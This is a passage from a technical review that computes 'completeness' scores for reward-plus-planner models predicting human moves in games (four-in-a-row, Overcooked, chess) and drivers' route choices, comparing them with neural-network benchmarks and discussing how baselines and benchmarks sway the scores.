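No published study seems to report completeness by name for a reward-plus-planner model of trajectories. Studies that use the term apply it to models of separate choices. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), for example, scores models of people choosing between two lotteries, between payoffs at different times, or between options with several attributes. Kleinberg and colleagues also applied the measure to field data on sequential decisions and repeated zero-sum games, but the theories they tested, about how people perceive randomness, contain no planner. The scores in this section are therefore calculated from prediction errors published for other purposes.

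In a game, the rules supply the reward, so researchers don't have to infer it. A low score then mainly reflects how far ahead the planner searches, how it evaluates positions it can't search to the end, and what mistakes it makes. But the reward and the planner can't be fully separated. Planners for large games stop searching long before the game ends and estimate a position's value with a heuristic, usually a weighted sum of features. If researchers fit the weights to human moves, the weights can capture preferences unrelated to winning. People may also play to pass the time or try out an idea, in which case the official goal is only part of their reward.

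### Four-in-a-row

Kuperwajs and colleagues published nearly everything needed to compute a completeness score. In their game, two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four pieces in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue. The data come from a mobile app, where 1.2 million users made 82.8 million moves in 10.9 million games between September 2018 and April 2019. Users played against a computer and always moved first.

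The planner starts with a heuristic that counts patterns on the way to four in a row, multiplies each count by a weight, and adds a bonus for central squares. From the current position, it evaluates some candidate moves, takes the most promising one, and adds the opponent's likely replies. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player, uses that reply's value to update the moves leading to it, and then extends whichever line of play now looks best. It discards moves with a low heuristic value. Two kinds of randomness produce humanlike errors. The heuristic's output is noisy, and on each move the planner ignores some randomly chosen features, like a lapse of attention. Earlier experiments had tested and refined this model, so a poor score would not just reflect a careless first attempt.

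The benchmark came from 25 feedforward networks with 5 to 80 hidden layers and 200 to 4,000 units per layer. Like the planner, the networks received only the current board. Kuperwajs and colleagues kept enlarging them until the test loss leveled off. The largest network had a log loss of 1.87 nats per move and predicted 41.71% of moves correctly. The planner had a log loss of 2.17 nats per move, estimated by simulation, and predicted 34.88% of moves correctly.

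Good evidence suggests that the network's error is close to the irreducible error. Its loss was nearly the same on validation and test data, so it was not overfitting, and slightly smaller networks made very similar predictions move by move. It also reproduced the average human pattern almost exactly on measures such as distance from the center and how often people block a threat. However, all 25 networks share one basic design, and a different design might find regularities they all miss. The convolutional networks that Kuperwajs and colleagues tried first did worse.

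The log loss of uniform guessing follows from the rules. The user has 36 open squares on the first move, 34 on the second, 32 on the third, and so on. Users made 7.6 moves per game on average. If every game had that length, the average of ln K, where K is the number of open squares, would be 3.37. Real games vary in length, and the longer ones add late moves with few open squares, which lowers the average. With an estimate of 3.35, completeness is

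(3.35 − 2.17)/(3.35 − 1.87) = 1.18/1.48, or about 80%

The next table shows how much this score depends on its assumptions. The third and fourth rows use hypothetical errors.

| Assumption | Naive error | Planner error | Benchmark error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 3.35 | 2.17 | 1.87 | 80% |
| Every game has 4 or 18 user moves | 3.02 | 2.17 | 1.87 | 74% |
| Irreducible error 0.1 below the network's | 3.35 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 75% |
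| Baseline that knows the popular squares | 2.80 | 2.17 | 1.87 | 68% |
| Share of wrong predictions | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 82% |

A user can make between 4 and 18 moves in a finished game, so the 74% in the second row is the lowest score that uncertainty about game length could produce. The choice of baseline affects the score more. Users tend to start near the center and spread outwards, so a rule based only on how often people choose each square at each stage of the game would predict much better than uniform guessing. Nobody has published the error of such a rule. If it were 2.5, using it as the baseline instead of the 2.8 in the table would make the planner only 52% complete.

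The 80% is based on predictions that the planner and the network made from the board alone, without information about who was playing, how strong that person was, or what had happened earlier in the game. In earlier work, Kuperwajs's group fitted the planner to individual players and found that the weights differed from person to person, so a benchmark that took the player into account would probably have a lower error. The score also depends on the opponent, because people might reach different positions against each other than against the app's computer player, which ran an earlier fit of the same kind of planner.

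### What the network revealed about the planner

The planner's top move differed from the user's in 2,698,483 test positions. Looking through these errors directly did not help much, because most positions after the opening occur only once, and a single surprising move could mean that the planner is missing something or that the user made a mistake. The network also predicted many of the planner's worst cases badly. In those cases, users had often overlooked an immediate win or moved more or less at random.

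Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore ranked positions by the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the planner's. They looked at the largest differences by hand, grouped positions with something in common, and wrote a new mechanism for each group. Before refitting the planner, they checked that the mechanism corrected its predictions in the positions that had suggested it. This led to three extensions, each added on top of the previous one:

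| Extension | What users do | Total gain (nats) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bias | Start in a corner, especially the upper left | 0.004 | 80% |
| Defensive weighting | Block an opponent who is about to win | 0.031 | 82% |
| Phantom features | Build or block lines that can never reach four | 0.022 | 81% |

Kuperwajs and colleagues report the gain of 0.031. The other two gains are inferred from their test statistics.

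The original planner sometimes failed to block an immediate threat because it scored attacking moves elsewhere so highly that it discarded the blocking move before searching it. This interaction would have been hard to guess, and users did not make the same mistake systematically. The defensive extension corrects it by putting extra weight on immediate threats, which keeps the blocking move in the search. Adding the corner preference to the heuristic improves the predictions, but the preference has no strategic purpose and describes a habit or a taste.

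The best version closes only about a tenth of the gap between the original planner and the network. One known remaining error is that when a game begins away from the center, the planner starts something new in the middle, while people keep playing near the existing pieces.

The third extension predicted the test moves worse than the second, although setting its new weights to zero would have reproduced the second version exactly. Kuperwajs and colleagues suggest that the new weights helped in some positions and hurt in others. But weights that do more harm than good should end up near zero, and overfitting is unlikely with more than 70 million training moves. The fitting procedure probably stopped short of the best parameters. It estimated each loss from 100,000 moves, with a sampling error of about 0.004 nats, and the third extension's loss was only 0.009 nats higher than the second's.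 The planner's best possible completeness may therefore be slightly higher than its fitted score.

### First attempts at unfamiliar games

People new to a game seem to plan much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 participants played each other at tic-tac-toe and 40 unfamiliar variants of it, and nobody played the same game twice. The variants differed in board size, the number of pieces needed in a row, and sometimes the goal. In some, completing a row loses the game.

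Collins and colleagues' main model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. It scores each possible move by how far it advances the player's goal and how much it obstructs the opponent's, then chooses each move with a probability that grows exponentially with its score. They compared it with uniform guessing and with an Expert Gamer that searches about five moves deep and uses a more sophisticated heuristic, like the planners researchers had used to model experienced four-in-a-row players.

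Over 9,892 moves, the log loss of the Intuitive Gamer, a one-move planner, was 0.68 nats per move lower than that of uniform guessing. The Expert Gamer, which plans deeper, improved on guessing by only 0.17 nats. Neither model has a completeness score, because no network was trained on these moves to estimate the largest achievable improvement. That improvement would be the denominator of both scores, so the Expert Gamer is 0.17/0.68, or 25%, as complete as the Intuitive Gamer. Its own completeness is therefore at most 25%, which it would reach only if the Intuitive Gamer captured everything predictable.

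Making a planner play better can thus make it a worse model of people. Collins and colleagues found that the Expert Gamer often favored strong moves that beginners don't see. When its search found that every move would lose against perfect play, it spread its probability widely, while people still had clear preferences. Late in the game, when there are fewer moves to consider, deeper planners predicted people about as well as shallow ones. The Intuitive Gamer predicted people less well on tic-tac-toe, which they already know, and on games where completing a row loses.

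The same study shows how to estimate a limit on predictive accuracy without training a network. Collins and colleagues asked another 314 people to watch recorded games and judge which move a player should make next. Many people judged the same 249 positions, so the researchers could split the judges into halves and measure how well one half's predictions matched the other's. The Intuitive Gamer came close to that level of agreement on most boards. However, this result concerns what people expect others to do, and a model could match those expectations closely while missing regularities in actual play.

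### Overcooked and the Boltzmann policy distribution

Overcooked is a video game in which two players share a kitchen and earn a joint reward by cooking and delivering soup. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used it to test a weakness of the Boltzmann-rational planner, which models each departure from the best action as an independent random error. Its predictions depend only on the current state, so if a cook walks the long way around a counter ten times in a row, the planner still predicts the short way on the eleventh trip.

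Laidlaw and Dragan replaced the distribution over trajectories with one over policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π. In this model, a person chooses a policy, probably a good one, and keeps to it. Each observed action updates the probability of each policy by Bayes' rule.

The difference shows up in the earlier example of a driver with a 10-minute and a 12-minute route. With β = 0.5, the Boltzmann-rational planner gives the slower route a probability of 27% every day, whatever the driver did before. Suppose instead that each driver has a habit of taking either the faster route on 90% of days or the slower one on 90% of days. The expected trips last 10.2 and 11.8 minutes, so the formula, applied to one day's return, gives the habits probabilities of 69% and 31%. The model first predicts the slower route with probability 35%, which rises to 74% after one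 slow trip and 88% after two.

A real game has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated the distribution with a neural network that takes the state and a vector of 1,000 random numbers as input. Each vector produces a different policy. They trained the network to produce policies that earn a high return, and used a second network to help keep the policies diverse. The starting distribution, before accounting for reward, favored policies that act consistently in the same state. They then drew 50,000 policies, simulated one game with each, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from the game so far. They did not fit any of these networks to human play, because the rules of the game supplied the reward.

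They tested the predictions on recordings of pairs of people playing together in three kitchen layouts. Carroll and colleagues had made the recordings for a 2020 paper, and each one lasts about three minutes, or around 1,200 steps.

| Predictor | Trained on human play | Uses past actions | Prediction of human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational planner | No | No | No better than random |
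| Boltzmann policy distribution | No | Yes | Nearly as good as behavior cloning |
| Behavior cloning | Yes | No | Good |
| Random policies without a reward | No | Yes | Similar to behavior cloning, mostly from predicting "stay" |

Laidlaw and Dragan plot the log losses without printing the values, so the scores are approximate. With uniform guessing as the baseline and behavior cloning as the benchmark, the Boltzmann-rational planner is about 0% complete and the Boltzmann policy distribution is close to 100%, though both scores could be misleading.

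### Why the Overcooked scores are uncertain

Most of the recorded human actions are "stay", which does nothing. This is unsurprising, since the game has six or seven steps per second and people don't press keys that fast. Uniform guessing is therefore a very weak baseline. If 60% of the actions were "stay" and the rest were divided evenly among the other five, predicting from these frequencies alone would give a log loss of 1.32, compared with 1.79 for uniform guessing.

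The model with random policies has no built-in information about making soup and learns about the person only from the current game, yet its overall log loss was comparable to those of behavior cloning and the Boltzmann policy distribution. If it were the baseline, the achievable gain would be close to zero and completeness would mean very little. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore also removed every step on which the person stayed in place, took "stay" out of the models' predictions, and compared the remaining probabilities. In this comparison, the random policies predicted poorly. The Boltzmann-rational planner did better than before, but still worse than behavior cloning and the Boltzmann policy distribution. Those two had similar log loss, though the Boltzmann policy distribution was slightly less accurate.

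Under log loss, these are two parts of one score:

−log P(action) = −log P(not staying) − log P(action, given not staying)

For a "stay" action, the loss is −log P(stay). Researchers can therefore report one completeness score for when people act and another for what they do. The reward should mainly help predict what they do. Their timing probably depends more on reaction times, which the planner leaves out.

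The Boltzmann-rational planner's score also depends on a fixed temperature. Laidlaw and Dragan set 1/β to 0.1, the highest value at which the simulated players still earned much reward. This is a sensible way to get a competent player, but not the best way to predict people. It is unknown how much better the planner would predict them with β fitted to human play, perhaps with an added probability of staying in place.

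Behavior cloning was a weak benchmark. The cloned policy was a small network with two layers of 64 units. It received hand-designed features of the current state and no past actions, while the Boltzmann policy distribution used the whole history of the game. Laidlaw and Dragan also decided when to stop training by how well the cloned policies played with copies of themselves, not by how well they predicted people. Among the alternatives they tried, cloning from the raw game state and generative adversarial imitation learning, a more elaborate imitation method, did about as well or slightly worse. A network that learned from scratch during each test game generally did worse.

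The missing comparison is with a recurrent network or transformer trained on human games with the full history as input. The new model was built to exploit people's habits in the kitchen, so a benchmark with that input would probably have a lower error than the cloned policy. Suppose the log loss is 1.79 for uniform guessing, 0.95 for the Boltzmann policy distribution and 0.90 for behavior cloning. With behavior cloning as the benchmark, the score is 94%. If a benchmark with access to the history reached 0.60, the score would fall to 71%.

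The two reward models can be compared because both used the same reward, so the difference between them comes from the planner. Letting past actions inform later predictions brought a model with no human training data close to one trained on human games. The Boltzmann-rational planner's failure doesn't show that the players were indifferent to delivering soup.

Some newer Overcooked research doesn't measure prediction in a useful way. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026), which presents a steerable imitation method, reports how closely behavior at various moments matches verbal descriptions such as "I maneuver around obstacles effectively." These similarity scores can't be converted into log losses.

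### Chess engines and models of human players

A chess engine is a planner with a known goal. Stockfish, one of the strongest, searches many moves ahead and gives each move a value in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Predicting human moves also requires a rule for mistakes, such as the Boltzmann formula. If three moves are worth 0, −50 and −300 centipawns and β is 0.01 per centipawn, the predicted probabilities are 60%, 37% and 3%. Researchers could fit β to human games and compute the log loss as they would for a driver.

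The benchmarks for such a score already exist. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict the moves of players at different skill levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest successor, Maia-3, and compares it with earlier models on 884,049 positions from Lichess, an online chess site. The paper's main table gives accuracies but no log losses, and it doesn't include an engine. The accuracies can still show how a planner's score falls as the benchmark improves. The last column below assumes an engine-based planner that predicts 40% of human moves and a random guess that is right 5% of the time, as with 20 legal moves.

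| Benchmark | Uses past positions or moves | Accuracy | Completeness of the assumed planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | No | 51.6% | 75% |
| Maia-2 | No | 52.0% | 74% |
| Allie | Yes | 55.7% | 69% |
| Allie with search | Yes | 55.9% | 69% |
| Maia-3 | Yes | 57.1% | 67% |

The planner makes the same predictions in every row, but its score falls by eight percentage points as the benchmark improves. Nobody knows how much further the benchmark can improve. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) puts the limit on prediction accuracy for amateur players far below 100%, because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

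Some of the improvement comes from better networks and some from additional inputs. In principle, the best move depends only on the current position and a few facts such as castling rights and repetitions. But people form plans and follow them, so earlier moves can help predict what they will do. Monroe and colleagues found that giving Maia-3 the previous seven positions improved its predictions substantially, while extending this to 31 brought no significant further gain. *Otter* (2026) reports a larger effect, with accuracy rising from 47.61% with the position alone to 55.23% with added information, including past moves and the clock. But Maia-2 reached 53.25% from the position alone in its own published tests, so a better network might have achieved much of that gain without the extra inputs.

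Time pressure matters especially for a planner, because it limits how far a player can search. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks to predict human moves, but gave only one of them the clock, the time limits and the pace of recent moves. On almost 1.5 million moves from May 2026, this information raised accuracy from 55.46% to 56.19%. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, the increase was 2.45 percentage points.

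In the same study, the average human move lost 60 centipawns when players had plenty of time and 136 when they had almost none. Players blundered in 11.6% of the positions with very little time left. The network with timing information blundered in 11.4% of them, and the one without it in 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the first network's input to show ample time on the same boards, its rate fell to 9.0%, so its errors depended on the clock and not just on the kinds of position that arise late in a game. An engine with a single β for all moves would also miss the effect of time pressure. Researchers could let β or the search depth fall as time runs out.

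According to *UniMaia* (2026), chess benchmarks commonly exclude the first ten plies (single moves by either player), where players may be playing memorized openings, and moves made under severe time pressure. Monroe and colleagues' test data leave out both kinds of position. A planner might look more complete when scored on the remaining positions than on whole games.

The player's identity is another possible input. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) cites earlier work in which tuning Maia to individual players raised its accuracy by four to five percentage points but required at least 5,000 games per player. A fair benchmark for an engine that uses the same parameters for every player would also leave out identity.

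### When search helps to predict people

The published results are better evidence of what search adds to a network than of how well an engine predicts on its own. Allie's search looks ahead using networks trained on human games and runs longer when it predicts that a person would think longer. This search raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, as the table shows.

Carlson found much larger gains among elite players. His model, Matilda, takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, has Stockfish evaluate them, and trains a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Before training, the adjustment is zero, so any improvement is relative to Maia-3's own predictions. The reduction in log loss rises steeply with the player's rating:

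| Player's rating | Reduction in log loss |
|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% |
| Over 3000 | 21.9% |

The small gains below 2800 are weak evidence about whether those players calculate, because Carlson had Stockfish evaluations for only a few of their moves. Those moves came mainly from slower games, which make up about 6% of the data for players rated above 2500. Above 2800, he also trained versions on the same data without the evaluations, and the comparisons indicate that the evaluations produced the gain. The gain was largest, at 41%, when the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it. This could be because elite players see the flaw by calculating or, more simply, because Maia-3 predicts poorly for players at the very top of its rating range.

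Either way, Maia-3 alone is too weak a benchmark for elite players. If uniform guessing had a log loss of 3.4 and Maia-3 had a loss of 1.2 for players rated over 3000, a planner that scored 80% against Maia-3 would score about 72% against a benchmark with a loss 21.9% lower than Maia-3's. Carlson's percentages divide the improvement by Maia-3's total loss, so they are not completeness scores.

Carlson also found that, before filtering, between 76% and 98% of the data from elite accounts (those rated over 3000) came from declared computer players or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. If researchers left those accounts in, an engine could get a high completeness score as a model of human chess by predicting the moves of other engines.

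## Scores when the reward is inferred: route choice and driving

Researchers who study route choice have to infer the reward (how much drivers dislike distance, turns or slow roads) from recorded trips. A completeness score then tests the inferred reward and the planner together. Only one of the studies below scored a naive rule, a reward model and a direct behavior model on the same held-out choices. Its reward model has a completeness score of 117%, mainly because the direct model was weak.

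### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on roads

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) treat each road segment as a state and each turn onto another segment as an action. The trip ends at a known destination. The reward is a weighted sum of segment features, such as length, speed category and number of lanes. The planner is Boltzmann-rational, with β absorbed into the weights.

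The method's name comes from the argument for this formula. Suppose a driver covers 136 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) requires the model to match such totals on average for the same trips. Many distributions over routes meet this requirement, including one in which the driver avoids interstates on all trips but one, then drives in circles on an interstate for 136 miles. The method chooses the maximum-entropy distribution, which spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow and has the Boltzmann form.

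To fit the weights, an algorithm compares the model's totals with the drivers'. If the model's routes include too much interstate driving, the algorithm lowers the reward for interstates, repeating such adjustments until the totals match. The difference between the totals is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the weights that make them match are also the maximum-likelihood weights.

A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination with the step-by-step formulas for Q and V given earlier. They become linear when written in terms of z(s) = exp V(s), the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from segment s to the destination:

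z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, s′)) z(s′)

where the sum runs over the segments s′ that the driver can turn onto, and z is 1 at the destination.

Transport researchers derived the same formula from the economics of choice. In the recursive logit model of Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström (2013, *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*), a driver chooses one road link at a time, weighing its utility together with the expected utility of the rest of the trip. They show that this is equivalent to a single logit choice among all possible routes, of which there can be infinitely many. The working version of their paper applies the model to a network with more than 3,000 nodes and 7,000 links. Zhao and Liang (2022, *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*) describe how the values are computed as a key difference between recursive logit and maximum-entropy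 methods. The recursive logit solves a system of linear equations, such as the one for z above, while maximum-entropy methods usually repeat the backward calculation until the values settle. Because the underlying formula is the same, a completeness score for a recursive logit is a score for a reward-plus-planner model.

The formula can fail when routes contain loops. Suppose a driver can circle a block in 4 minutes and return to the same junction. With β = 0.5 and a reward of minus one per minute, the model predicts that the driver will circle the block 14% of the time on each arrival. If eight such loops start at the junction, their terms, about 0.14 each, add up to more than 1. The sum over routes is then infinite, and the model can't make predictions. Barnes and colleagues (2023) prove the general condition for a finite sum in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google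 Maps*. Roughly, a route's probability must fall faster with length than the number of routes grows.

Overlapping routes can also distort the predictions. In the earlier example, a driver has a 10-minute route to the right and two 12-minute routes to the left, and the formula predicts a right turn 58% of the time. If the slower routes differ only in which side of a square they pass, drivers may treat them as one route and turn right 73% of the time. Fosgerau and colleagues propose an added attribute, called link size, that corrects the utility of overlapping routes. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) instead lets the scale of the utilities, which corresponds to β, differ from link to link. Either change could raise completeness without changing the model's estimate of how much drivers dislike a minute of travel.

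### The studies and their errors

The Pittsburgh data come from 25 taxi drivers, who carried GPS recorders for about three months and covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and tested on the rest, so the same drivers appear in both sets. The test trips included 55,725 turns at junctions with more than one option. The reward had weights for road type, speed, lanes and turns, plus a separate weight for each segment. The direct models were Markov models, which predict a turn from earlier turns at the same junction by drivers with the same recent route or a destination in the same part of the map.

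In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 20% of the trips and tested on the other 7,403. They compared several reward models with each other, but not with a direct model.

Zhao and Liang used taxi trips recorded over six days in April 2015 in a part of Shanghai with 712 road links. They kept 24,470 trips of at least 15 links, because about 80% of shorter trips followed the shortest path and the models hardly differed on them. This filter also makes the shortest path a weaker baseline. They divided the trips randomly into five groups, tested on each group in turn, and drew the training trips from the other four.

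Barnes and colleagues trained their models on 110 million trips by Google Maps users and evaluated them on 10 million others, splitting the two sets by date. They compared most of the models in nine metropolitan areas, using 360,000 evaluation trips. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared reward-based and direct models of drivers, but the drivers were simulated.

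| Data and task | Error measure | Naive error | Reward model error | Direct model error | Completeness, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, next turn | Log loss | 0.781 | 0.240 | 0.319 | 117% |
| Same, with time and traffic in the reward model | Log loss | 0.781 | 0.201 | 0.319 | 126%, with unequal inputs |
| Pittsburgh, next turn | Wrong predictions | 53.6% | 9.0% | 13.8% | 112% |
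| Pittsburgh, route to a known destination | Distance not matched | 27.5% (fastest route) | 17.4% | 37.5% | No valid score: the direct model is worse than the baseline |
| Pittsburgh, 20% of trips for training | Log loss per route | Not reported | 6.85 | No direct model | Naive and direct errors |
| Shanghai, route to a known destination | Log loss per route | Not reported | Plotted only | Plotted only | Naive error and exact values |
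| Google Maps, nine areas, driving | Log loss per route | Not reported | 2.88 | No direct model | Naive and direct errors |
| Simulated drivers | Robot's reward | – | – | – | All three prediction errors |

Google has a practical reason to avoid direct models in Maps. Barnes and colleagues point out that a reward needs one value per turn, which Google can compute in advance and combine with a fast route search. A direct model's predictions depend on the destination, so a simple table would need a separate set of entries for every destination on the map. The model would also have to run at every step of every route request. These are good reasons not to deploy a direct model, but researchers could still train one on a single city as a benchmark.

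### Why the Pittsburgh score exceeds 100%

The 117% is unlikely to be due to chance. The reward model's log loss is 0.079 nats lower than the best direct model's. Even if the difference in their losses had a standard deviation of 1 nat and was identical for every turn within a trip, the standard error over about 1,900 test trips would be only 0.023 nats.

Scarce data is the main explanation. A Markov model can use only past turns that match its conditions, and matches become rare as the conditions become more specific. When Ziebart and colleagues divided the map into a 2 × 2 grid of destinations, the log loss was 0.319. It rose to 0.365 with a 40 × 40 grid and 0.551 with a 2,000 × 2,000 grid. With unlimited data, knowing the destination more precisely could not have made predictions worse. The reward model needs fewer matching trips because its weights for speed and road type apply everywhere.

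The lookup table is also a weak kind of model because, unlike the reward model or a neural network, it can't learn from similar junctions and destinations. The best direct model therefore used the destination's quarter of the map at most, while the planner used its exact location. Some of the reward model's advantage may come from this extra information and not from the assumption that drivers pursue a reward. A neural network given the remaining distance after each possible turn would be a fairer benchmark.

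Giving the planner a trip's end point can also help it unfairly when the driver didn't know where the trip would end. This may have happened in the data Ziebart and colleagues used, because they divided the GPS traces into trips wherever a taxi moved slowly for some time, and some drivers may have been looking for passengers. Zhao and Liang avoided this problem by keeping only trips with a passenger on board.

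Even without a good benchmark, the published errors give a lower bound on the reward model's true completeness. Guessing has a log loss of 0.781, and log loss can't be negative, so no model can improve on guessing by more than 0.781. The model without time and traffic improved on it by 0.541, so it is at least 69% complete (0.541/0.781), apart from sampling error. This bound is McFadden's pseudo-R-squared with equal shares as the null model.

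The lower limit on completeness depends heavily on the baseline. A table of how often drivers made each turn from each road segment, with no information about their destinations, has a log loss of 0.322. The table achieves 85% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Measured against this table, the reward model reduces log loss by only 0.082, and its completeness could be as low as 25%.

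### Scarce data and unseen destinations

Zhao and Liang compared the recursive logit with a behavior-cloning network and with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, using 100, 1,000 or 10,000 training trips. The adversarial method trains a policy network to generate routes that are hard to distinguish from recorded ones, and trains a second part, which contains the reward, to distinguish them.

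In the main test, cloning and the adversarial method both predicted significantly better than the recursive logit, so the recursive logit would score below 100% with cloning as the benchmark. Zhao and Liang then tested the methods on destinations that did not appear in the training data. With 100 or 1,000 training trips, cloning did much worse than the other methods, so the recursive logit would score above 100%. With 10,000 trips, cloning was about as good as the adversarial method and better than the recursive logit. The recursive logit has few parameters to fit, so its own performance barely changed with more data. Its score would fall mainly because cloning improved.

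The adversarial method did better than cloning throughout the main test, but this is weak evidence for models with a reward and a planner. Its predictions come from the policy network, not from a planner using the learned reward. That network has the same structure as the cloning network, so the difference must come from the training. Cloning learns only from recorded trips, while the adversarial method also generates thousands of simulated choices at each training step. The near-tie on unseen destinations after 10,000 trips suggests that cloning's main problem was scarce data, not its network design. Zhao and Liang also tested generative adversarial imitation learning, which simulates routes too but doesn't recover a reward. It consistently did worse than the version with a reward, though not by much in the main test.

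Both networks also used inputs from a planner, including the length of the shortest path from the current link to the destination and the number of turns along it. When Zhao and Liang removed the destination features from the adversarial model, many of its generated routes got stuck in loops. Its edit distance, the share of a route that would have to change to match a real one, rose from 0.228 to 0.829. These features are legitimate inputs for a benchmark because anyone who knows the map and the destination can compute them.

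Including the driver's identity could strengthen a benchmark further. For the 50 drivers with the most trips, it lowered the adversarial model's log loss from 4.21 to 3.87 nats per route.

Swamy and colleagues studied learning from scarce data in a simulation where they knew the simulated driver's true reward. A robot car had to merge in front of that driver's car to avoid two slow trucks. The reward model assumed that the driver cared about things like avoiding collisions, staying in lane and making progress, and learned only their weights. The direct model was a neural network with three layers of 128 units. In the first experiment, the driver behaved exactly as the reward model assumed, so the model class was complete by construction.

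With the reward model, the robot could merge in front even before it had data on how the driver reacted to other cars. The network didn't learn to predict that the driver would make room from existing data or from the robot's own attempts. It succeeded only when Swamy and colleagues added examples of the best possible merge, and then needed about ten times as much data as the reward model. A larger network might not have helped, since the missing examples were the main obstacle.

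These results can't be converted into completeness, because Swamy and colleagues measured how much reward the robot earned, and a robot can earn more with a worse predictor of people. In another experiment, the simulated driver aggressively tried to stay in front. The reward model wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, so the robot merged and earned more than it did with the network. The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and the wrong prediction happened to compensate for that.

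### Linear and neural rewards

Barnes and colleagues compared a linear reward, a neural network and a reward with a separate weight for every road segment. The results below are for driving in the nine metropolitan areas, and all except the fastest route use the same type of planner.

| Reward | Exact route matches | Route overlap | Log loss per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time only (fastest route) | 40.3% | 65.7% | Not reported |
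| Linear | 45.5% | 69.7% | 3.93 |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% | 3.59 |
| A weight for every segment | 49.3% | 71.0% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus segment weights | 50.3% | 70.9% | 2.88 |

Nobody knows the best possible rate of exact matches. With the fastest route as the baseline, the last model would be 80% complete if that rate were 53%, and 50% complete if it were 60%. The denominator is the same for every row, so it cancels when two models are compared. The linear reward is 52% as complete as the last model, the neural network 59%, and the segment weights alone 90%.

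Most of the improvement over a linear reward comes from treating each road separately, not from a more flexible formula for combining road features. The weights learned for individual road segments partly correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive weight that cancelled the error. Such a weight can't help on a road that is missing from the training data. When Barnes and colleagues tested the reward learned for each region in other regions, accuracy fell.

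The choice of planner had less consistent effects. In Pittsburgh, a planner that considers all routes had a log loss of 6.85 per route, compared with 7.91 for one that compares only the best route after each turn. But Ziebart and colleagues fitted the first planner to a limited set of reasonably good routes. If they also used that set to compute the test probabilities, excluding the bad routes explains some of the difference. In the Google data, the all-routes planner was worse with a linear reward (4.44 against 3.93) and slightly better with the most detailed reward (2.89 against 2.97).

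The planner in the table combines the two approaches. It considers all routes for a fixed number of steps and only the best route after that. It was most accurate with ten steps. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, but the evidence is weak, because the share of routes the combined planner matched was only 0.23 percentage points higher than the next best planner's.

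### Exact matches and route overlap

Like accuracy, exact matches and overlap don't use the predicted probabilities, so they can't replace log loss. Predicting the most common route doesn't always give the highest average overlap. Suppose 40% of drivers take route A, 30% take B and 30% take C, and B and C share 80% of their length but nothing with A. Predicting A gives an average overlap of 40%, while predicting B gives 54%. In the Google data, adding the neural network to the segment weights increased exact matches but slightly reduced overlap.

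For the segment weights, log loss gives a different result from the other two measures. On their own, the weights match more routes than the linear reward, but their log loss is almost seven times as high. Overconfidence could explain this. The model adds corrections for individual segments to a hand-made reward, so it may have no easy way to rescale the whole reward, which would have much the same effect as fixing β at a bad value. It could then rank routes well while giving almost no probability to many of the routes people take.

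Zhao and Liang's edit distance is even more lenient than overlap. When several real trips share an origin and destination, Zhao and Liang compare the predicted route with each and keep the best result. For one origin and destination, they found 59 trips along 12 routes. If all 12 were in the test set, a model that always predicted the rarest one would get a perfect score.

A low rate of exact matches doesn't imply low completeness either. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students which of seven routes they would take between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. The most popular routes in the six situations together account for 42 of the 126 answers, so even the best rule that ignores who is driving would be right only 33% of the time. The students disagreed most about this pair of places, so other trips should be easier to predict.

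Barnes and colleagues report that their worldwide model increased route accuracy by 15.9% over a baseline of travel time with hand-tuned penalties, from 42.8% to 49.6% of routes. The 15.9% is the gain divided by the baseline's accuracy, whereas completeness is the gain divided by the largest gain possible.

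## Finding the predictable behavior that a reward model misses

A completeness score can be low because the reward lacks a feature that people care about, the planner is wrong, the model ignores memory or habit, or the model treats different people as if they were the same. The score alone isn't enough to tell which cause is responsible.

Suppose commuters choose between a bridge and a tunnel, and a reward model always gives the bridge a probability of 75%. In fact, the probability is 90% on three-quarters of trips and 30% on the rest. Under log loss, the naive error is 0.693, the model's error is 0.562 and the irreducible error is 0.397, so the model is 44% complete. Every explanation in this table fits those numbers:

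| Cause | Trips with a 30% probability of taking the bridge |
|---|---|
| Missing reward feature | Trips in the rain, when drivers dislike the bridge |
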